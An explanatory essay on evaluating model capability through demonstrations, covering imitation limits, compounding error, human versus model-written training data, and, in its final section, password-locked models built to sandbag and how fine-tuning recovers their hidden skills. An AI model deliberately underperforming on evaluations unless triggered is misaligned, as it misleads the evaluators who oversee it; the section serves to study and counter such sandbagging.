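A model trained on demonstrations copies the teacher's average behaviour across all the situations that look the same to the model. This is true even when training is perfect, so more demonstrations of the same kind don't help.

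Imitation can also hinder later learning. In the door game, a student that imitates first and then trains on rewards does worse than one that trains on rewards from the start. It has to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. Weihs and colleagues propose that a student imitate its teacher only in situations where it can reproduce what the teacher does, and learn from rewards in all others. In their experiments, this worked better than imitation or reward-based training alone.

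Those experiments used simulated agents in grids and virtual rooms. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about how experts work, so it may often be able to infer why an expert opened a particular file. Evaluators can also ask experts to write down what they noticed and remembered, though people can't always explain a hunch. Or they can have the expert work with only the information the model will have. In one of Weihs and colleagues' tests, students learned best from teachers whose view was closest to their own.

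### The same method can cost people and models different amounts

A person and a model might both be able to use the same two methods, but each do better with a different one. Suppose a programmer has to fix a bug in a program that has reliable tests. Writing and checking twenty different fixes would take all day, so the programmer reads the code carefully and makes one change. A model can write twenty quick fixes in parallel and run the tests on all of them.

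As an invented example, suppose the programmer's considered fix works 80% of the time, and the model's imitation of that approach works 40% of the time. Each of the model's twenty quick fixes works only 15% of the time, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. Human demonstrations wouldn't include this approach, because trying twenty quick fixes would waste a person's time.

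The quick approach is better only when correct answers are easy to recognise and wrong attempts do no harm. If the first wrong fix ended the task, the quick approach would succeed 15% of the time, and imitating the programmer would be better.

A model's wide recall can also change which method is best. A model may have learned the commands for hundreds of obscure tools, whereas an expert tends to use the few they know well, so the expert's demonstrations show only those. A model's weaknesses can change the best method too. People often click through a graphical program because it's quick for them, but a model that misreads the screen might do better by typing commands. A model that loses track over long stretches may need to stop and write itself summaries, even on a project that a person could keep in mind for an afternoon.

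There is less direct evidence on which methods are easy for models than on computation per token. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study of nine models, found that step-by-step work could help on all its tasks, which ranged from mathematics to calendar planning and navigation. So a model can benefit from writing far more than a busy expert would. Comparisons of human and AI hackers are a better source of evidence on differences in method. Lists of model weaknesses also go out of date quickly, so an evaluator has to find out what the model being tested can do easily and reliably.

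### Why compounding error is a different problem

A model can also fail at the expert's approach because its training included too few of the situations that the approach leads to. Suppose a model is imitating an expert's log, mistypes a file name and gets an error message. The expert never made that mistake, so no demonstration shows what to do next. The model then becomes more likely to make another mistake, a problem researchers call compounding error.

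Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad it can get. Take a task of *n* steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let *J* be the expected total cost. Let δ be the chance that the learner departs from the expert's action at a given step, measured in situations that the expert reached. An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell then guarantees only that

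$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + n^2\delta.$$

The bound grows with *n*² because the first mistake can happen at any of the *n* steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra loss can be as high as 10. If the task is twice as long, the limit rises to 40. The bound is tight, so on some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of the length.

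Ross and colleagues reduce the growth with a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train the learner on the expert's own demonstrations.
2. Let the learner attempt the task, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

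The learner now gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. After enough rounds, the guarantee for the best learner becomes

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,n\,\delta' + \text{a constant}.$$

Here δ′ is the lowest error rate that any one learner could achieve across all the situations collected, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1 and the error rate is again one in a thousand, the middle term is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200. The extra cost grows in proportion to the task's length only if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file, *u* can be as large as *n* and the bound is quadratic again.

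Compounding error is part of the training shortfall. DAgger keeps the same expert, learner and approach, and only adds demonstrations from situations where the learner needs them. If that fixes the failure, the model was capable of following the expert's approach.

DAgger does little to close a strategy gap. If the expert's approach includes an unstated step that the model can't take, the expert will take the same step when correcting the model, and δ′ will stay high. In the door game, a teacher who answers questions will keep pointing to a door that the student has no way of choosing. A failure that persists through many rounds of correction is therefore less likely to come from compounding error. It could still mean that the model has a better approach of its own or that it can't do the task at all.

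Few evaluators could run DAgger with human experts, because the experts would have to comment on every situation the model reached. The quadratic bound is probably too pessimistic for language models, since their original training data include many examples of people making mistakes and correcting them. Even so, a test based on recorded logs of long tasks is likely to involve some compounding error, which has the same visible effect on the score as a strategy gap.

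### What happened in Go

The board game Go is a clear case of a machine doing better by its own approach than by imitating people. To build its program AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict experts' next moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time. DeepMind then had the network play against itself, training it to win games rather than predict moves.

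AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started from random play and learned only by playing itself. It won 100–0 against the AlphaGo version that had defeated a champion, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Wollowski, 2024), lecture slides on DeepMind's paper of the same name.

This score doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the two programs also differed in their networks and in how they searched for moves. For a closer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. This network predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught one, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Anyone who judged the design by how well it played after imitating people would have badly underestimated it.

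This comparison is limited evidence for capability evaluations, for two reasons. First, AlphaGo Zero acquired its skill through an enormous amount of practice, so the comparison concerns what a network can learn, not what an already trained model can do. Second, the human games were only as good as their players, so part of the difference in strength must come from the players' skill rather than from any difficulty in copying human methods. Redwood's minimum bound already allows for the players' skill.

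DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same kind of self-training for chess, and people could perhaps have demonstrated part of its approach. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving positions that illustrate the concepts. At least some of AlphaZero's knowledge therefore lies within the set *S* of approaches that a human can carry out, although four players' improvement on selected positions does not show that people could play like AlphaZero.

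Evaluators could in principle close part of a strategy gap in the same way, by teaching experts the model's methods before recording their demonstrations. But the grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero only because it was already superhuman. Evaluators who can extract a successful method from a model have usually learned that it can do the task, so they no longer need demonstrations to find out.

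### How far this applies to language models

The gap between human and model methods is probably smaller for language models than it was in Go. AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, whereas language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing. Their chains of thought are usually in ordinary language and use methods that people would recognise. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the model succeeded by naming the spouse and then the city, as a person would when explaining the answer. The small transformers that followed the rotations also worked as a careful person with a notebook would. In both cases, the model's best approach was the human one written out in full, which a patient expert could have demonstrated.

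Much of the strategy gap caused by limited computation per token may therefore come from steps that people leave out of their records, but models may also need to write more than even a patient expert would. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the rotation task in words, along with a table showing the result of every rotation. Reasoning began to help only when the models could write at least 512 tokens, though the shortest lists had just four rotations, which a person with the same table could work through in four short lines. The researchers cut the reasoning off partway, so these models might still learn to solve the task as briefly as a person does. Their proofs also apply to any chain of thought, including one that humans can't read, so useful reasoning could include steps that no expert would write.

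A model's best methods are likely to overlap least with human methods where the work takes a model and a person different amounts of time or effort. For example, people have written very little about how to work as twenty copies of oneself, because nobody has had to. Even where a model and a person use the same method, a solution may be easier for the model to follow in its own wording and step size. If so, models should learn less from solutions written by people than from equally correct ones written by models, and researchers can test this directly.

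## Do models learn less from solutions written by humans than from those written by models?

In one of the few direct tests, a model learned far less from solutions written by people than from those written by another model. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, 2025) collected solutions to the same 50 mathematics problems from people and from a model, then trained copies of a second model on each set. The copies trained on human solutions answered 4% to 6% of new competition problems correctly, compared with 19% for the copy trained on model-written solutions.

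### The same 50 problems, solved by people and by a model

The copies were of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, meaning it had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The problems came from an online forum for competition mathematics and ranged in difficulty roughly from the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, to the national olympiad.

The model-written solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. Such models write long chains of thought in which they try an approach, check it and go back if it fails. QwQ attempted each problem 512 times, and for each problem the researchers kept one solution that reached the right answer. They picked solutions of a few thousand tokens to roughly match the length of the human solutions.

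The test consisted of 256 problems from two contests held in 2024 and 2025. Each trained model attempted every problem 64 times. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that were correct. Under majority vote, a problem is solved if the most common of the 64 answers is right.

| Training data | Average length in tokens | Pass@1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 solutions from QwQ | 3,400–3,800 | 17.10% | 27.73% |
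| 50 solutions from QwQ | 3,444 | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| 50 human solutions, version 1 | 2,679 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| 50 human solutions, version 2 | 2,840 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| 50 human solutions, version 3 | 3,088 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| 50 human solutions, version 4 | 3,171 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| Version 4, first machine edit | 2,591 | 7.82% | 17.97% |
| Version 4, second machine edit | 1,367 | 10.03% | 15.62% |
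| *Larger comparison model, no extra training* | – | 11.72% | 16.14% |

The comparison model in the last row, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, is more than twice the size of QwQ and specialises in mathematics, but it doesn't reason at length the way QwQ does.

Twenty to fifty solutions are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so Du and colleagues attribute the gain from QwQ's solutions to a change in how the model approached problems rather than to new knowledge. An evaluator who had only the first human set would have measured 5.5%. The base model scored 5.4% without any training when the researchers put 20 of QwQ's solutions in its prompt.

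The human solutions look less bad when the model is scored by majority vote. After training on version 1, the model's most common answer was right on 15% of the problems, close to the larger model's 16%, though single attempts were right only 5.5% of the time. The model could evidently reach more of the answers than its single attempts suggested. Even so, by majority vote it solved fewer than half as many problems as the copy trained on QwQ's solutions.

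### Four versions of the human solutions

The people who wrote the solutions were volunteers who had competed in mathematics and were now students, professors and engineers. They went through four versions:

1. They wrote down their thinking in great detail, often in more depth than a textbook would. The researchers told them not to copy the style of reasoning models.
2. They divided each solution into phases under headings such as "But wait...", which marked a mistake or an obstacle, and "Let's try another approach".
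3. They added a section near the start that worked through special cases or a much simpler problem, as a teacher might with a struggling student.
4. They put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them.

The fourth version came from a comparison with QwQ's solutions. A reasoning model might find that angles A and B of a triangle are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. People usually write up a solution after finding it, so they tend to state the conclusion first and the supporting steps afterwards. A model that imitates them has to produce the conclusion before writing the steps that lead to it. This should be hard, by the earlier argument about computation per token.

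Yet putting the steps in order didn't help, and none of the later versions did better than the first, though the differences between the four versions are small and may be due to chance. The volunteers were changing their work to make it easier to copy, roughly as Hugh does in Christiano's game. But Hugh learns from a judge which features of his work the learner can't reproduce, while the volunteers had to guess.

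The two machine edits did raise pass@1. For these, an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, revised the version 4 solutions by inserting moments of checking and self-correction. It also cut repetition, which made the solutions shorter. Du and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more uniform structure, but pass@1 still didn't exceed the larger comparison model's.

### What the model-written solutions had

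To find out what made QwQ's solutions effective, the researchers trained on variants of them, always with 50 examples. Almost nothing they changed mattered much:

| Variant of QwQ's solutions | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| All with wrong final answers | 21.21% |
| Without the ten commonest phrases such as "but wait" | 18.70% |
| Ten hard problems, five solutions each | 19.38% |
| Ten easy problems, five solutions each | 21.20% |
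| Shorter solutions, 2,421 tokens on average | 19.67% |
| Longer solutions, 6,049 tokens on average | 23.30% |

Correctness can't explain why the human data did poorly, since wrong solutions from QwQ worked about four times as well as the volunteers' solutions. Length can't be the main reason either, because the shorter QwQ solutions were shorter than any of the four human versions. The result for phrases may explain why the headings in version 2 didn't help, since including the words "but wait" in the training data doesn't make a model start checking its work.

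Having a model write the solutions wasn't enough either. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to solve the 50 problems in an exploratory style, kept thousands of its correct solutions, and trained the base model on those. Pass@1 was about 12%, higher than with the human solutions but no higher than the larger comparison model's. The majority-vote score was no higher than with version 1. According to Du and colleagues, the chat model's reflections were shallow, including those it added when asked to edit its work. They suspect that the underlying structure of QwQ's reasoning made the difference, though they don't isolate what that structure is.

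### How far to trust the comparison

The experiment covers one base model, one subject and 50 problems. When the researchers trained smaller models on QwQ's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B stayed below the comparison model's score and Qwen2.5-14B rose only slightly above it. So in this experiment, the advantage of model-written reasoning depended on the size of the model trained on it.

The training settings also favoured QwQ. The researchers chose the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the model's weights, by trying several values on QwQ's 50 solutions. Pass@1 was 19.29% at the value they chose, but it fell to 6.52% at ten times that rate and 8.53% at a tenth of it, almost as low as the 5% from the human solutions. They then used the same rate for the human solutions, which may have needed a different one. Some of the gap between 5% and 19% could therefore come from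 poorly tuned training, which an evaluator could fix by tuning the settings for human data separately.

The human solutions were also less consistent than QwQ's, because several volunteers wrote them, each in their own style. Du and colleagues think this inconsistency made the human set harder to learn from, especially with so few examples. QwQ's writing may also have been unusually familiar to the base model, since both models come from the Qwen team. The researchers remain optimistic that carefully curated human reasoning could work just as well, and they have published all four versions for others to try.

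### Earlier and later comparisons

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) had already found the same pattern with larger training sets. The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 models generate solutions to problems from MATH, a large collection of competition questions, and kept the correct ones. To compare these fairly with human solutions, they used only the roughly 5,000 questions that had at least one correct model-written solution. They trained one copy of the model on one human solution to each question and another copy on one of the model's own. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better.

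Their explanation was that the model's own solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. But solutions from a different model also worked better than human ones. The smaller PaLM 2-S did better when trained on solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L than on human solutions, even though the human set covered more questions.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, used perplexity to measure how familiar a text is to a model. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, *L* from the first section. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure about each token, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. For the two small models they tested, answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 had much lower perplexity than human answers to the same questions.

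They then trained both models on each kind of answer, with at most 1,000 examples per task. The table gives the models' accuracy on new questions of the same kind.

| Task | Mistral 7B, human answers | Mistral 7B, GPT-4 answers | Llama 2 13B, human answers | Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.4% | 59.7% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Competition algebra (MATH) | 20.6% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
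| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 68.0% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

Claude's answers gave similar results. Across GPT-4 and Claude as writers, Mistral and Llama 2 as the models trained, and five tasks, training on model-written answers worked better than training on human-written ones in 19 of 20 comparisons, although the differences for Llama 2 on programming were tiny. On school mathematics, Mistral scored 41.3% before any training. Training on a thousand human solutions raised its score by about 2 points, while training on a thousand GPT-4 solutions to the same questions raised it by about 18.

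Training on the human answers could also damage skills it wasn't meant to teach. Mistral's score on school mathematics dropped from 41.3% to 25.8% after it trained on human explanations of common-sense questions. When it trained on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions instead, the score rose to 46.2%.

GPT-4 explains more than people do, but Ren and colleagues found that the extra detail didn't account for the gap. On algebra, the human solutions averaged 162 tokens and GPT-4's normal answers about 330. When they asked GPT-4 for more detailed, step-by-step answers, the length rose to about 450 tokens, and the accuracy of Mistral trained on them fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. Accuracy was 22.3% when Mistral was trained on human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded to a similar level of detail.

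In a newer study, *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of correctness and familiarity. They used a larger model to write solutions to MATH problems, sorted these by whether the final answer was right, and trained two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both reached a best score of 23% with the model-written solutions. With human solutions, Gemma scored 17% and Llama 19%, the same as they had scored without training when given four worked examples in the prompt. Gemma learned more even from the model-written solutions with wrong final answers than from the correct human ones.

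Chandra and colleagues report each model's highest test score from any point in training, which inflates all the figures somewhat. They suggest two reasons for their result. The model-written solutions had a lower loss at the start of training, so they were closer to what the small models would have written. And a solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound steps. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions improved the results, which supports the first reason.

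All these studies took their human answers from existing datasets, and written-up solutions such as those in MATH leave out much of the work behind them. The human and model solutions therefore differ in how much of the work they show, as well as in who wrote them. Du and colleagues' smaller experiment is a better test of whether authorship itself matters, because its volunteers tried to write down their thinking in full.

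### Is the problem the human author or the unfamiliar style?

If unfamiliar style is the problem, a model should also learn badly from other models whose style differs from its own. Ren and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers. The two versions had the same meaning and level of detail, but the small models were less likely to produce the wording of one of them. Training on that less familiar version always gave lower accuracy. With GPT-4's answers, Mistral's accuracy on algebra was 30.3% after training on the familiar wording and 23.1% after training on the unfamiliar wording. With Claude's answers, Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics was 43.3% and 32.6%. These losses were about as large as those from human data, even though models wrote all the answers.

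Similarly, *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned more from their own reasoning than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. According to the paper, the stronger model's reasoning differs in level of abstraction, notation and step size, so the learner has to adapt to a new style while also improving.

In the 2026 forum post with the pirate experiment, the experimenters trained several student models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday chat requests. They then tested the students on instruction following, multiple-choice questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The students mostly kept their ability to follow instructions and answer multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at mathematics, especially on the harder problems. Removing the few simple sums in Alpaca made no difference.

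The experimenters considered four explanations:

- **The students imitate a weaker teacher.** This can't be the whole story, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than they are.
- **Surprising text pushes the weights around erratically.** But perplexity only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers from another model had higher perplexity than the chat answers and did much less harm.
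- **The training adds something like random noise to the weights.** To check this, the experimenters trained students on a mixture in which one label in the prompt went with the student's own style and another with the teacher's. The students did badly at mathematics only under the teacher's label, and random noise would have hurt them under both.
- **The students take on a style of reasoning that they are bad at using.** By style the experimenters mean habits such as which steps a model takes, how it breaks up a problem, what it checks and how it lays out its work. Qwen models, for example, normally format their mathematics heavily, and they stopped doing so after training on answers from a small Llama model.

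They favour the last explanation and offer five pieces of evidence for it, each of which they consider weak by itself. The best is that students usually recovered after a little training on chat answers they had written before they were trained on the teacher's output. Those answers had nothing to do with mathematics, so they can hardly have retaught it. Second, students performed better when the experimenters started their solutions with words from the original model. Third, the number lists did little harm, as one would expect if the damage comes from a change in reasoning style, since the lists contain no reasoning.

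The other two pieces of evidence come from changing what the students learned. Some Qwen models can answer either directly or after reasoning separately first. When the experimenters trained these models only on direct answers and then switched the reasoning back on, the models lost less. The experimenters also put examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them for the test, so that the student would associate the new style with that prompt. This protected two large students fairly well and two others less.

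Other ways of recovering the lost ability only partly worked. Giving a student model up to 64 attempts narrowed the gap to its original performance without closing it. Reinforcement learning restored performance only in some cases. When the experimenters trained all of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's weights, instead of the small set of added weights they normally trained, the model stayed somewhat impaired even after training on its own answers.

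All the teachers in these experiments were models, so we can only infer that human demonstrations do the same kind of damage. The inference seems reasonable, because Ren and colleagues found that human answers were even less familiar to their models than answers from other models. But the experiments also differ from an imitation test because they trained students on chat answers, which can't teach them anything about olympiad problems. An expert's demonstrations of the tested task might teach a student enough to make up for the loss of its usual style.

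Perplexity predicted learning well in Ren and colleagues' paraphrase test but poorly in the off-model study, perhaps because the texts were surprising for different reasons. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is for any reason, and the unpredictable numbers in the number lists are surprising without affecting how a model reasons. In the paraphrase test, the surprising text was a worked solution, so a model that learned it also learned a new way to reason. If that is right, an evaluator can't tell from perplexity alone whether a set of demonstrations will do harm.

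The pirate experiment also supports this. A model trained on its own answers in pirate talk lost little or nothing on mathematics, presumably because it still reasoned in its own way while using pirate vocabulary.

The older comparisons, which used Mistral 7B and Llama 2, may understate how much human demonstrations would hurt a modern reasoning model, though nobody in these studies has measured that. The experimenters point out that current models learn through reinforcement learning to reason in their own style and have no such practice in anyone else's. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 had much less of this training, so they probably benefited less from using their own style.

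### Clear explanations may not be the best training data

A study of question answering suggests that evaluators who want better demonstrations could be wrong to ask their experts for clearer explanations. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models on four kinds of reasoning: the long, rambling chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, summaries of these chains, explanations of them, and short structured reasoning that followed a fixed rule. They also asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate how easy the reasoning was to understand.

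Training on the rambling original reasoning produced the most accurate models, but people found it the hardest to understand, rating it 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort. The structured reasoning was much easier to follow but produced less accurate models. None of the four kinds of reasoning was written by a human, and the narrow task was to match events that overlapped in time. Still, the result suggests that demonstrations that are easier to read aren't necessarily better for training.

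### Human reasoning that did help

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *REL* (Simonds and Lau, 2024), which compared two ways of training GPT-4o mini on AIME problems. One used the standard published solutions, which go straight to the answer. The other used "worked solutions", which include first ideas, failed attempts and checks. Without training, the model got 6.66% of the test problems right. With the standard solutions it scored between 4% and 6%, even after training on 1,000 of them. With 100 worked solutions it reached 18.89%. The larger GPT-4o rose from 12.0% to 22.22%.

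The worked solutions began with a person solving problems aloud while software transcribed the speech. In one transcript, the solver misreads the number of lily pads in a puzzle, notices the mistake, wonders whether a standard method applies and looks for something simpler.

Before training, however, Simonds and Lau cleaned up each transcript, had GPT-4o mini and o1-mini expand it with more brainstorming, reflection and checking, and then edited the result by hand. GPT-4o mini was therefore learning partly from its own wording. The experiment shows that a human's way of solving a problem can help a model a great deal, but it can't show that the model would have learned as much from the human's own words.

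The human contribution still seems to have been necessary. When Simonds and Lau just prompted models to reflect and backtrack, they got superficial imitations of both, much as Du and colleagues did with their chat model. The trained models also used certain strategies, such as solving a simpler version of the problem first, only if the human examples had shown them. But when the human examples included slips in algebra, the model began to make mistakes in calculations that it had previously got right.

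The evidence is thin in other ways. The first author wrote all the worked solutions himself, so the result may depend on one person's talent for thinking aloud. Simonds and Lau describe their test as three runs through the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, in which case the rise from 6.66% to 18.89% would be from 6 correct answers out of 90 to 17. But they also write that this comparison used problems from 2023 and earlier, the same years as the training problems, so it is unclear how separate the two sets were. Overlap alone wouldn't explain the result, though, since the standard solutions came from the same years and brought no gain.

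The worked solutions succeeded where the volunteers' solutions failed, although both tried to record the whole process of thought. Simonds and Lau captured speech as it happened, while the volunteers wrote. One person supplied every worked solution, which avoids the mixture of styles that Du and colleagues blamed. The model that learned from the worked solutions had also helped to write them, and it was a finished assistant, whereas Qwen2.5-32B was a base model. Any of these differences could explain the result, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

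Success with a small curated dataset isn't necessarily evidence for human demonstrations, because models may have written some of the solutions. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 817 solutions and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%. They chose those solutions by quality from a pool that included official solutions, others by human experts and AI specialists, and more from DeepSeek-R1 and other models. They don't break the final 817 down by author, and Du and colleagues count the project among those that train on the reasoning of stronger models.

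Ye and colleagues also sorted solutions to 500 of the problems into five levels of quality, regardless of who had written them, and trained a model on each level. The model trained on the top level scored about 15 percentage points higher on the AIME than the one trained on the bottom level. Solutions in the top level had to be well organised, explain their steps and include thorough checks of the work. Reasoning models routinely write out such checks and people seldom do, so the quality levels may partly reflect whether a person or a model wrote the solution.

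Another result from the same study matters regardless of who wrote the solutions. Ye and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 100,000 solutions from a public collection called NuminaMath, and its score on the 2024 AIME dropped from 16.5% to 6.5%. They attribute the drop to uncurated reasoning in the solutions. An evaluator who tested the model only after training it on that collection would have reported 6.5% for a model that can reach 57.1% after training on fewer than a hundredth as many examples.

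## When have a few demonstrations been enough to bring out a hidden capability?

Researchers have checked how well imitation tests work by hiding a skill in a model and then trying to recover it with demonstrations. In the main experiments, by Greenblatt and colleagues, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. This is the best evidence that imitation tests work, although the experiments left little room for a strategy gap.

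Nobody knows the true capability of an ordinary model, so evaluators can't say how much a test has missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding a skill in a password-locked model. They measure what the model can do with the password, then test how close their methods get to that level without it.

### How researchers build a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues started with a capable model and a much weaker one. For each practice problem they collected a good answer and a poor one written by the weak model. They then trained the capable model to give the good answer when the prompt contained a password and the poor answer otherwise. With *x* for a problem, the training set was

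$$D = \{(x,\ \text{poor answer})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ \text{good answer})\}.$$

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the prompts paired with poor answers contained a different sentence, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model couldn't treat just any odd sentence as the password.

The researchers used four main tasks and kept separate problems for locking the models, for unlocking them and for the final test.

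| Task | Problems | Capable model | Source of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | Deepseek 7B Coder | GPT-4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek 7B Math | GPT-4 |
| Explaining mistakes in programs | 3,726 | Deepseek 7B Coder | GPT-4 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | The answer key |

No human expert wrote the solutions in these demonstrations. The programming set also contained only problems that GPT-4 could solve, so none were too hard for the demonstrator.

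Later studies often report results as the share of the hidden performance that came back:

$$R = \frac{\text{score after fine-tuning} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with the password} - \text{locked score}}.$$

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 56% after fine-tuning, *R* is 90%.

### What the demonstrations recovered

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were hardly better than four. In a talk on the work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Krasheninnikov (2024) says that eight examples recovered most of the performance on MATH. When the researchers used a single demonstration, they trained the model on it at least 256 times. They chose among three training lengths using scores on the test problems, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new problems.

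The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, since a single letter teaches the model little and is easy to memorise.

Demonstrations of one kind of problem also recovered the model's skill on other kinds. The researchers trained a model on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, such as algebra, and tested it on the others. It did as well as a model trained on demonstrations from every branch. The same happened when they trained on problems of one difficulty level. When they locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either task also improved the other. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked other subjects even when each had its own password, though on the multiple-choice questions this depended on the subject.

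In one variation, the lock was the problem's language and notation instead of a password. The model gave good answers to mathematics problems in English and poor answers to problems in Spanish with plainer notation. A few good Spanish solutions restored its performance, although it had never seen a good solution in that format while the researchers were locking it.

Weaker demonstrations, such as Llama 7B's answers, recovered less of the hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from testing Claude 3 with demonstrations from an earlier, presumably less capable Claude.

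Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether the skills came back so easily because they had been hidden only at the end of training. They trained tiny models to apply a series of simple functions to four digits, locking some models from the start of training and others only afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

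### When there were no good demonstrations

The researchers also tried to unlock the models using only a checker that marked answers right or wrong. They ran 50 rounds of expert iteration, in which a model trains on its own best attempts. They also tried a method that compares pairs of the model's answers and makes the better one more likely. Both methods recovered most of the performance on programming and on explaining mistakes.

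The methods did much worse on mathematics. Without the password, the model imitated Pythia 1B, which is very bad at mathematics, so it produced few correct solutions for the training to reinforce. Krasheninnikov reports that the same methods worked fairly well when the locked model imitated a stronger Pythia model. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning couldn't find any good behaviour to build on.

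Even mediocre demonstrations helped with this problem. A little fine-tuning on solutions from Pythia 7B, followed by reinforcement learning, often reached a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The demonstrations only had to get the model to the point where some of its own attempts succeeded. In these experiments, how far reinforcement learning could correct the result of an imitation test depended heavily on the model's starting point.

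Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their experiments may overstate how well reinforcement learning works. They trained the weak models to imitate the good answers so that the poor answers would at least be attempts at the task, but a real model with a hidden skill might produce nothing useful.

### Later tests on other models

Hofstätter and co-authors compared several elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They built password-locked models and a tougher kind, called circuit-broken, with extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Hofstätter and co-authors recommended fine-tuning as the best method. Prompting could also bring out hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked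 on programming. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals, came last. Le and colleagues dispute that ranking of steering, but they also found that fine-tuning works well on ordinary password locks. They locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions, and for each model fine-tuning recovered an average of between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance.

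The UK AI Security Institute ran a more realistic test with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model about ten times the size of those in the original experiments. The researchers trained each version to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B when locked. One, called Cedar, performed poorly on many kinds of task, while the other, Oak, performed poorly only on capture-the-flag challenges. Oak's "password" was the number of spaces used to indent the description of its tools.

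A second team tried to elicit the full performance of both models. The rules allowed them up to 16 demonstrations per task, to represent an evaluator who can get only a few human-written examples, though Claude Opus wrote these. The team chose to use one per task, trained the model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored best.

For Cedar, this always raised performance above the level the model reached with its password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a capture-the-flag demonstration during the exercise. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score on those challenges rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 points from the password.

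By the formula above, *R* for Oak was about 270%. Part of the excess over 100% may come from keeping the best-scoring version, but the result also shows that a model's score with the password isn't necessarily the most it can do. The password brings out the behaviour that the researchers planted, and the model may have a better one. A recovery of 100% therefore shows that fine-tuning found the planted skill, but not that the evaluator has measured the model's full capability.

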